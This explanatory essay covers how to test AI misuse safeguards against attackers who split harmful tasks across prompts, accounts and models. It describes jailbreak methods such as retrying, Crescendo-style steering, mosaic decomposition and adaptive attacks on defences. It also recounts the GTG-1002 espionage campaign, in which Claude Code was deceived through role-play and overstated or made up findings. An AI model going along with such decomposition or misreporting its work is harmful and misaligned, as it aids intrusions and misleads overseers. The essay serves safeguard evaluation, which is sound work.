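# Testing AI misuse safeguards against attackers who split tasks across queries and models

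## Background: safeguards and the attacker who splits a task

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from helping with serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into computer systems. Evaluators test safeguards by playing an attacker who wants the forbidden help and recording whether they get it. The result depends a good deal on the kind of attacker they play. Someone who types one bad request and gives up is easy to stop. An adaptive attacker adjusts each attempt based on the results of earlier ones. Such an attacker can avoid making the bad request at all by using what researchers call decomposition, which means splitting the task into parts that look harmless, asking for each part separately and combining the answers.

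Suppose, by way of comparison, that a research office takes written orders from the public. It writes about nearly anything, but its owners forbid one report, a full account of a certain company's coming merger. They allow chapters on the company's history, debts and rivals, and on merger law, and the office sells such chapters to students and investors every day.

### What surrounds a deployed model

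Developers usually combine several safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic listed the cyber protections of its model Claude Fable 5 as classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection for the model GPT-6 Astra. These safeguards differ in how much of an attacker's activity they can inspect.

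| Safeguard | What it can inspect | Its counterpart in the research office |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation in progress | The writer, who may decline an order |
| Classifiers on input and output | A request, a reply, sometimes the conversation so far or the model's internal state | A clerk who reads each order and each finished page |
| Account monitoring | Past requests from an account, sometimes from several accounts | A bookkeeper who goes through the order book |
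| Access limits | Who the user is and what permission they hold | A doorman who checks membership cards |

Before release, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals and rewarding it for declining. This changes the model's behaviour but doesn't remove its knowledge. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and other member companies, a model trained this way may still comply when someone rewords the request, breaks it into steps or sets it in a different context. Models have nevertheless become better at refusing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests run on the model alone, and OpenAI notes that they measure only one of several layers of safeguards.

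A classifier is a separate program that reads the request, the reply or both and estimates whether the text breaks a rule. Some classifiers are language models with written instructions, and others learn from labelled examples. Probes take less compute to run and work on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A classifier can block a reply before the user receives it. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that classifiers that rely on written instructions are prone to fail when an attacker splits a malicious prompt into benign-looking steps or spreads it across different accounts.

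Account monitoring works on stored records, so it can detect patterns that a check on one message misses. It requires a log of conversations that users may not want anyone to keep. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk and has widened the context its monitors review for those users. An attacker with several accounts can still spread queries across them so that each account's record contains less evidence.

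Access limits depend more on who the user is than on what the prompt says. Much security work is dual-use, meaning defenders and criminals perform the same steps. Anthropic argues that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorization, and a prompt seldom establishes either. Anthropic therefore expects to block the riskier dual-use requests on Fable 5 until it can better restrict them to people it knows to be legitimate. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers.

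These safeguards cover only the developer's own service. The developer cannot inspect what a user does with the model's outputs elsewhere, or what the same user asks of another developer's model.

### Four ways to get the forbidden report

The simplest strategy is to retry. The customer orders the merger report, gets a refusal, rewords the order and sends it again. This can work because a language model's output varies. *Explained*, Kumari's 2026 newspaper guide to jailbreaks, cites Microsoft's observation that a prompt that fails once may give a different result when someone modifies or repeats it.

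Steering takes more patience, because the customer opens with ordinary questions about the company and gradually moves the conversation until the writer is producing the merger report, though no one ordered it outright. Microsoft researchers described one such technique, Crescendo, in 2024, and Microsoft said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Attackers can easily combine steering with retrying. In one set of tests for Astra, OpenAI lets attackers adapt over several turns and gives them *n* attempts. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*.

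In both strategies, the office hands over the report its owners forbade. At least one page breaks the rule, and a more careful clerk could have stopped it. People usually call this a jailbreak, meaning that the attacker gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

Now suppose the customer orders the chapter on debts on Monday and the chapter on merger law on Thursday, perhaps under another name, and combines them at home without ever asking for the full report. The office accepts orders like these from students. The writer has followed the rules, and the clerk has read every page and found nothing wrong, but the customer still has the report or something close to it.

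There may still be one chapter that no careful office will write, such as the few pages that name the merger and draw the conclusion. Those pages may also be the easy ones. So the customer buys the difficult chapters from the good office and the last one from a careless writer who could not have analyzed the debts. In a test of this strategy, the good office is the target model, the capable model whose safeguards are being tested. The careless writer is a helper model, which is weaker and has few or no safeguards.

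Splitting a task among requests or models differs from a jailbreak because the harm can come from combining answers, none of which is forbidden on its own. Better refusal training does not obviously help, since a model that obeys its rules perfectly can still contribute to the harm. The office could prevent this only by turning away students who want to read about merger law.

Writers don't always distinguish splitting a task from jailbreaking. Kumari counts breaking a request into smaller steps as a way to jailbreak a model, and real attackers often lie about the purpose of each step. For testing, it is more useful to ask whether any single reply broke the developer's rules. If one did, a better filter on single replies might have caught it; otherwise, the developer needs a different defence.

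### From the limits of filters to several models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave an early formal statement of this problem in *LLM Censorship*. They define censorship as a function that leaves a string *x* unchanged if it is in *P*, the set of permitted strings, and otherwise replaces it with some permitted string, such as an apology. They then give three arguments against relying on such a function.

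Two of them concern censors that judge meaning. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so no censor can tell harmful programs from harmless ones in every case. Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, so they add an argument about outputs of limited length. If a user may hold a private, reversible code that the model can write in, any innocent-looking reply might be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A censor that has to treat an encoded text like the original must then permit everything or nothing. This holds only if the model can apply the code accurately, which the models of 2023 often could not.

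The remaining argument, which the paper calls Mosaic Prompts, relies on splitting the forbidden text into permitted pieces, not on disguise or on judging meaning. The forbidden text is *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where the *e*'s are the permitted pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. An attacker who knows *S* can request each piece in a fresh conversation. The censor checks each piece against *P* and correctly passes it, but never receives *S* or the pieces together. In a footnote, the paper credits Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea, in which several robots, each bound never to harm a human, together poison someone through acts that look innocent to each of them.

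Glukhov and colleagues call defence against such attacks "in most cases futile", but their own caveats don't support so strong a claim. The attacker has to know the structure and which pieces to ask for. In their extreme example, a user can spell out any forbidden text with a model that will print single letters, but only if the user already has the text and so learns nothing. A customer who can draw up the merger report's table of contents, choose the chapters that matter and tell whether they fit has already done part of the work. How much the office adds depends on what the chapters contain that the customer didn't already have, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that someone must assess this case by case.

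The argument also assumes a censor that judges each string separately. They expected censors with a wider view to remain vulnerable to mosaic attacks, but a record of a user's queries does at least let a censor see some of the pieces together. They recommended that developers treat misuse as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring to reduce a risk that nobody can remove. A version of the argument, *Position* (2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues have since studied the computational limits of filtering in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025).

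Experiments followed in 2024. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) extended the idea from one model to several. They gave the hard but benign parts of a task to a capable model and the easy but malicious parts to a weak one. That summer, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguished two kinds of attacker in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. A "security adversary" tries to force one forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" tries to learn something from permitted outputs, and can partly succeed.

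Partial success needs a different measure. In the experiment, a small helper model received a multiple-choice question from a benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. It wrote subquestions, put them to a larger model behind a filter, and used the replies to choose an answer. If the helper gave the correct answer probability *p*₀ before this exchange and *p*₁ after it, the leakage is *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀). Multiplying by *p*₁ keeps trivial gains from counting as large ones. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 have the same ratio, but the leakage from the second is a hundred times smaller.

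The experiment compared this decomposition attack with PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt to get it past another's defences. On the biology questions, with the model Mistral-7B as helper, mean leakage was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR. A typical attack took six exchanges, and the filter raised 0.34 flags per attack for decomposition, against 1.15 for PAIR. On the chemistry questions, decomposition with the same helper also leaked more than PAIR (0.48 against 0.32), but the difference was not statistically significant. PAIR was at a disadvantage because the experiment used only questions that the filter already rated as unsafe, and PAIR had to get a direct answer to them. The multiple-choice questions also did not test whether someone could make anything with the answers. The experiment does establish that a weaker model can learn answers that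 a filter is meant to withhold while the filter raises few flags.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any mechanism that limits this leakage makes the model less useful to legitimate users, who want much of the same information. Fable 5's cyber classifiers, for example, block some requests that are benign or low-risk but not clearly safe. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it wider than on earlier models.

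### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made the main decisions. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up.

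The operators built a framework to split each attack into separate technical tasks and assign them to instances of Claude. Every task, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The framework held the wider plan, and the instances had no access to it.

But the attack relied on deception as well as on splitting the task. Anthropic writes that "the key was role-play": the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and persuaded Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic's shorter public account, posted alongside the report, describes the small tasks and the false story together as jailbreaking. Anthropic has not published anything that shows how much each contributed. Some of the tasks, such as testing stolen credentials, would look legitimate only to someone who believed the story.

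Refusal training did not stop Claude from being used in the operation. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but by then the campaign was under way. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

The account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and the company notes that it can see only the use of Claude. If the operators gave other parts of the work to other models, Anthropic's records would not contain them.

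## Stating what the test must show

Whether the GTG-1002 campaign counts as a failure of Claude's safeguards depends on what they were claimed to prevent. The campaign disproves the claim that nobody can use Claude to break into an organization. It is hardly any evidence against the claim that a beginner working alone cannot do so, because the attackers were a state-backed group with its own attack framework. "The safeguards are robust" could mean either claim, so it can't be tested until someone specifies which one is meant.

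To make the claim testable, an evaluator has to specify five things. One is the harmful outcome, or what the attacker must end up with, such as control of a protected network. An evaluator who looks only for harmful replies will miss an attacker who combines harmless replies to reach that outcome. Another is the attacker's skill. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers' risk thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out expert, well-funded groups, who may be able to do the most harm.

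The evaluator must also set the attacker budget (hours, money, accounts and queries), the model pool (the models the attacker may use), and the attacker success rate at which the safeguard fails. The evaluator should state whether that rate is a share of attempts or of tasks, because a safeguard that stops 95% of attempts may stop very few tasks if the attacker can keep retrying.

### The UK institute's guidance

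The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute. The guidance sets out five steps, beginning with a written requirement. For example, if a developer's usage policy forbids malicious cyber attacks, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. AISI recommends also stating which threat actors the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. Otherwise, the requirement covers every user with any budget, and a single successful attack would violate it.

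The developer then lists its safeguards. Some act on people who already have access to the model, some keep people out, and some, which AISI calls maintenance safeguards, keep the others working over time. Next, the developer gathers evidence, which may come from red teaming (people playing the attacker), fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to collect or check this evidence. Finally, the developer plans regular reassessments and writes an argument that the evidence meets the requirement and will continue to meet it. Outsiders should be able to criticize this argument.

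A developer could follow all five steps and still not know how much red-team success is too much. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses what to measure and what threshold corresponds to a given level of risk. AISI gives its answer in a joint paper with researchers at Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

### From red-team hours to risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system keeps risk below a stated limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant would give real help towards large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than some amount *T* of expected harm. The assumed attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two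 weeks on the attempt.

The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red teamers may take the requests in any order, reword them, break them into parts and use anything a novice could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. They need only the information, so they can put an answer together from several conversations. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards.

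From these curves the developer estimates *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. The next step is to work out how that delay affects an attack. Experts estimate *p*_pre(*t*), the probability that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds with an assistant that has no safeguards. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. The safeguards add *E*(*r*) days but don't change what the novice has learned by the end, so

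*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose 60 requests, at two a day, give a novice a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 45 days, the novice reaches the same 10% on day 75. Many people will have given up by then, and that is where the reduction in risk comes from. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

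where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying. The developer calculates *R* once for the safeguarded assistant and once for a world without the assistant, using a separate success curve for each. The difference is the risk the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for the assistant without safeguards, evidently a misprint.)

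Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this model. They concede that some are false but think the developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors tend to overstate the risk. For an attacker who splits tasks, the most doubtful assumption is that a novice will send the safeguarded assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unsafeguarded assistant, and only take longer. An attacker with a helper model would send the safeguarded assistant only some of those requests.

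Letting the red team split requests and use other models partly fixes this, because any time they save that way lowers *E*(*r*). But it works only if the red teamers actually split tasks and use models as good as the attacker's. If they spend their hours rewording prompts instead, the estimate of *E*(*r*) will be too high and the estimated risk too low.

The model also holds the number of attempts per year constant, although an assistant known for helping might attract people who would never have tried otherwise. It treats attempts as independent, but someone may publish a universal jailbreak (a reusable technique that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain), which would help every attacker at once.

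Clymer and colleagues address this last problem by continuing red teaming after release. If the model's risk forecast exceeds *T*, the developer must fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month. To check that a month is fast enough, they simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and risk took three months to cross the threshold. But the result depends on example parameters, and they call the one-month limit arbitrary. The approach works because the imagined attacker needs weeks or months to do harm. They acknowledge that the case is difficult to make where a few requests are enough, and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

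The argument requires a red team that is more competent than the people it imitates. The hypothetical developer therefore hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and makes sure they hold no equity in the company. It also gives them at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice would have. Such a team is plausibly more competent than a lone beginner, but it would be much harder to argue that it is more competent than a group like GTG-1002.

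Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is more useful for finding which estimate a deployment decision depends on, and its output should not be read as a measured risk. If halving *E*(*r*) pushes the risk past *T*, a developer should know how hard the red team tried to halve it.

### Choosing the model pool

The safety case lets red teamers use other AI models but doesn't specify which ones. The choice of models can decide the result when an attacker splits tasks.

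Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the obvious helpers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove their guardrails, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. An attacker who runs such a model on their own hardware needs no account, and no company keeps a log or can ban them. A test that uses a helper with its refusals intact does not represent this attacker well, and it makes the target's safeguards look better than they are.

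Rival commercial models are often more capable than open ones, but they have their own safeguards and account checks. An attacker can send each part of a task to whichever company allows it, so a developer that leaves rival models out has tested its safeguards only against attackers who don't use them.

Older versions of the target belong in the pool for as long as people can still use them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused far less than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests, so an attacker with access to both would send Sol whatever Astra refused.

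A reasonable pool of helpers includes a very compliant model as well as a very capable one, because the parts of the task that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave to their weak model call for willingness more than ability. Testing only the most capable helper would save money but miss this.

Any pool of models the evaluator picks will go out of date. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models were also improving quickly. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146.5 on the same index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. An evaluator who chose DeepSeek-V3.2 as the strong helper in December had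 a better candidate within two months and an even better one by April. These estimates are rough, and the interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as two earlier closed models: Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow cyber tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but rated it well below the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis,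 argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Even by the larger estimates, a test result soon goes out of date. Once an open model matches the target on the relevant tasks, the attacker can download that model and avoid the target's safeguards. Well before then, better helper models will be able to do parts of the task that once required the target.

So an evaluator should rerun the test when a new model would clearly improve the pool, or when the target or its safeguards change. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions other developments that can change what users get out of a model, such as fine-tuning access, new agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out long tasks) and newly discovered ways around safeguards. Nobody will notice every such event, so it makes sense to set an expiry date as well. Given a four-month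 lag in general capability, three months seems about right and a year far too long.

### What the evaluator may test

A developer can give evaluators the product as customers will use it, or separate layers, such as the model without its classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that red teams attack systems as developers will deploy them, and says that testing all the safeguards together can expose weaknesses that separate tests miss. But if an attack on the complete system fails, nobody can tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked its reply.

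Evaluators have reason to ask for two versions of a model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, asks for one close to the deployed version and another without safety filters or safety training. The unrestricted version shows what the model can do if someone gets past its safeguards. It also lets a grader tell whether a safeguard worked or the model didn't know the answer. Without it, a model could pass a safeguard test because it was too weak to help.

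Account bans are awkward to test. If the developer enforces them, red teamers spend much of their time replacing accounts, and the results become erratic. If the developer waives them, red teamers can behave more recklessly than a real attacker, who would lose accounts. Clymer and colleagues leave the accounts open, but tell red teamers when they would have lost one and add time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks. Since that team can't buy stolen identities, experts must estimate how much time illegal methods would save.

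In the safety case, the developer trains its safeguards against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get answers to the entire set of requests before the next update, whereas a real novice could use only a few answers a day. The test version therefore updates after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

| Choice of access | Likely effect on the result |
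|---|---|
| Classifiers off | The product looks weaker than it is, but the test isolates the model's own refusals |
| One classifier on a fixed set of prompts | The classifier looks stronger than it is, because nobody adapts to it |
| Bans enforced, few replacement accounts | Safeguards look stronger than they are against attackers who can easily get more accounts |
| Bans waived, no time penalty | Safeguards look weaker than they are |
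| Bans waived, time penalty added | The bias depends on the estimated cost of a new account |
| Red team knows less about the safeguards than attackers will | Safeguards look stronger than they are |

Testing under one set of access conditions may not show how safeguards work for every customer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, recommends judging safeguards separately for each major deployment, since the same model may have different protections on different platforms. It also finds that current evaluations focus on the model and don't cover all the other layers, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

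### An invented example

Suppose a developer claims that a team of four professional security testers will complete no more than 5% of a set of 100 tasks, each representing one stage of a break-in at a well-defended company. The team has 200 hours in total, $20,000 of credit for the target model, ten accounts and three open-weight helper models without safeguards. The developer leaves its classifiers on and enforces bans. The team completes three tasks, so the safeguards pass.

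The pass is evidence that no well-known, easy method defeats the safeguards in all cases. A skilled team that could retry, split tasks and use helpers got little out of the deployed system in 200 hours, and it would probably have found such a method if one existed.

If the team completes three of the 100 tasks, the test doesn't show that the true success rate is below 5%. Even if the tasks were a random sample of what attackers need, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The test would show with 95% confidence that the rate is under 5% only if the team completed at most one task. These calculations also treat the tasks as independent, but a method that works on one will often work on others.

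The timing of the successes also matters. If all three came in the last 20 hours, after the team had found a method, another 200 hours at that pace would produce 30 more. If they came on the first day and nothing followed, the safeguards look much better. The developer should publish the curve of successes over time along with the total.

The test's budget is also smaller than a real attacker's might be. Two hundred hours is five working weeks for one person, while Clymer and colleagues consider novices who may spend months and have more than $20,000. The test ends when the developer bans the tenth account, but an attacker who can get an eleventh can continue. The result gives no direct evidence about attackers who pay for a rival commercial model or wait for the next open-weight release.

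The same 5% can also represent different amounts of harm. If a break-in requires every stage, three scattered successes may be worthless to the attacker. But if any one of the tasks could do serious damage by itself, the developer should have set the limit at zero.

If the team had instead completed eight tasks, the claim would be false, because one team with the stated budget is enough to refute it. It is harder to tell whether better safeguards on the target would have helped. If a baseline run showed that the three helpers could complete seven of those tasks by themselves, better safeguards on the target could have prevented at most one of the eight.

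## Why tests with one prompt and one model overstate robustness

The team in that example had 200 hours, but many published safety scores come from a much lighter test. The evaluator sends each harmful prompt once, to one model, in a fresh conversation, and counts the replies that break the rules. Conley and Chang (2026) point out in *Proprietary Problems* that HarmBench and AILuminate, two widely used collections of test prompts, both work this way.

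If 2% of the replies in a test break the rules, an attacker's chance of getting what they want can be higher than 2%, because they don't have to stop after one prompt. They can resend it, try another model, split the task or redesign the attack around the defence. These options raise the attacker's chances by different amounts and for different reasons.

### Retrying

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per attempt, the chance over 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

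Real attempts are seldom independent. A model may refuse some requests nearly every time and comply with others fairly easily, and repeating the first kind achieves little. The average first-attempt success rate is 2% in every row of this table.

| How the 2% arises | Tasks completed within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds on 2% of attempts | 64% |
| Half the tasks succeed on 4% of attempts, the rest never | 44% |
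| A tenth of the tasks succeed on 20% of attempts, the rest never | 10% |
| 2% of the tasks succeed every time, the rest never | 2% |

Uneven difficulty can only lower the figure, because each extra attempt adds less than the one before it. The easy tasks therefore gain less from their higher rate than the hard tasks lose from their lower one. A test with one attempt per task returns 2% in all four cases, so to tell them apart, the evaluator has to repeat the same tasks and plot the share completed against the number of attempts.

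Account bans also lower an attacker's chance of success. If each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban, an attacker with one account and up to 50 attempts succeeds about 28% of the time, less than half the rate without bans. An attacker with a second account can try again after the first is banned.

The formula assumes that *p* is fixed, but an adaptive attacker who learns from each refusal may have a much better chance on the fortieth attempt than on the first. That attacker's overall chance of success could therefore exceed 64%.

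### Switching models

Suppose an attacker can try each task once on each of three models, which comply with 2%, 5% and 20% of tasks. If the models fail independently, all three refuse a task with probability 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.745, so the attacker completes about 25% of the tasks. The first model's developer, testing it alone, would report a 2% success rate.

Most of that 25% comes from the least protected model. The cross-model gain, meaning the pool's success rate minus that of its least protected model, is only about five points here. If the third model also complied with every task that the first two allow, the gain would be zero, because the pool and the third model alone would both give the attacker 20%. If no two models ever complied with the same task, the pool's total would be 27%. Some overlap seems likely, because developers train against many of the same known attacks and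 blatant requests are easy for any model to recognize.

Three percentages published by three developers therefore can't be combined into a figure for the pool. An evaluator has to give every model the same tasks, record the results task by task, and check whether the answers are useful, since a model that complies readily may not know enough to help.

An attacker who both switches models and retries has a better chance than one who does only one of these. With ten tries at each of the three models, again assuming independence, the chance of success rises to about 95%. That figure is too high, perhaps by a lot, because of the overlap between models and because some tasks are harder than others.

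### Splitting the task

An attacker who retries a request or sends it to other models needs only one success, but an attacker who splits a task needs every part to succeed. If a task requires ten requests and each gets through 95% of the time, the chance that all ten get through on the first try is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Retrying each refused request once raises the chance for each part to 99.75%, and for the whole set to about 97.5%.

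Splitting the task also leads to far fewer refusals. An attacker who asks for the forbidden result outright, with a 2% chance of success per attempt and up to 50 attempts, is refused about 31 times on average. An attacker who splits the task and allows two tries per part is refused about 0.5 times on average. A developer who flags suspicious accounts by counting refusals would probably catch the first attacker and miss the second.

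Correlation between the ten requests raises the chance of completing the set on one try above 60%, and up to 95% if they always pass or fail together. But if a refusal depends entirely on the content of the request, retrying the same request doesn't improve the chance. If the model will never supply one of the parts, no number of retries will complete the set. Another model can supply the missing part, as the weak model did in Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's experiment.

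A split task can also fail because an answer is wrong. If each answer that gets through is correct 90% of the time, the chance of getting ten correct answers with one try each falls from 60% to about 21%. Retrying each refused request once raises it only to 34%, because the attacker can see a refusal but may not notice a mistake. An expert would notice more mistakes, so splitting favours attackers who already know the subject. A test that checks only whether requests get through will make splitting look easier than it is.

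### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

These calculations use invented rates. The broadest recent comparison of measured rates in single-turn and multi-turn tests is by Conley and Chang (May 2026), who work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. The multi-turn tests comprised 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

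| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
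| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The single-turn rates are shares of prompts, and the multi-turn rates are shares of attacks. Most of these models now have successors, so the table is more useful for comparing the two kinds of test than for judging current products. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same single-turn rate, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is more than twice as high. A buyer who saw only single-turn scores would also rank Gemini 3 Pro well ahead of Nova 2 Lite, even though Nova 2 Lite has the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models.

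Amazon's three Nova models had oddly low multi-turn rates, 26 to 35 points below their single-prompt rates. An attacker with a whole conversation can always send one prompt and stop, so extra turns can't make the best available attack any worse. The two tests must therefore differ in something besides the number of turns. They use different attacks. The most successful single prompts dealt with hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, while the multi-turn topics ranged from murder to branded content. Different topics could explain part of GPT-5.4's rise as well as Nova's fall.

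Some of the rise might also come from attackers having more chances. If attempts were independent, about ten tries with a 2.74% success rate would reach GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate, and fewer than seven with an 18.10% success rate would reach Gemini's. Conley and Chang did not compare their adaptive attackers with someone who sends the same number of unconnected prompts, so their figures can't separate the effect of adapting from that of retrying.

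Chance can't explain the larger differences. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks on average, so GPT-5.4's rate has a margin of error of roughly four points. Attacks within one conversation probably aren't independent, and counting each of the roughly 97 conversations per model as a single observation would widen the margin to about nine points. Even then, the rate would remain far above 2.74%.

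It is harder to say how much harm the rates represent. Conley and Chang used the success labels in Cisco's existing data without regrading the replies, and they left the mix of automated and human grading outside the scope of their report. Cisco's researchers also picked some prompts because they were known to succeed often. The tests used models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, so they don't cover all of the layered safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

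#### Decomposition within a conversation

Conley and Chang analyzed five strategy families, including information decomposition and reassembly, in which the attacker splits a request across several turns. Averaged across all the models, the families had similar success rates, from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, with decomposition in between. Success rates varied much more by model, with a gap of 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least resistant models within each family.

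This is a mild form of splitting, because the pieces stay in one conversation, where the model can read the earlier ones and a classifier could too. Cisco's decomposition result therefore doesn't measure how well an attacker would do by spreading the pieces over separate conversations, accounts or models. Role-play did better than decomposition within one conversation, but it might not if the pieces were spread out this way.

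#### Cisco's interest in the result

Cisco concludes in its summary that if no model withstands repeated attack, protection has to come from outside the model, through guardrails and monitoring. It adds that the findings are meant to inform products such as its own AI Defense. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said more cautiously that added guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. Cisco's commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong. The repeat should use the same goals in both tests and include a published account of the grading.

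The same pattern appears in Cisco's earlier tests of eight open-weight models, where multi-turn attacks had success rates two to ten times higher than single-turn attacks.

There is much less evidence for biology. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, reports that Cisco's researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It doesn't give the number of attempts or define success. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, links the story to an 88% success rate. That figure matches the highest rate in the May study, which covered all kinds of topics, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for biological weapons.

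### Defences that had passed fixed attacks

A defence can also look strong because its creators tested it only against attacks that weren't designed for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each of 12 recent defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero in earlier tests. They used automated methods that repeatedly revise an attack based on the results, and they held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the 12 defences.

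Two of the defences rely on how the developer arranges trusted instructions around untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four separate filters, and 71% of the time against the fourth.

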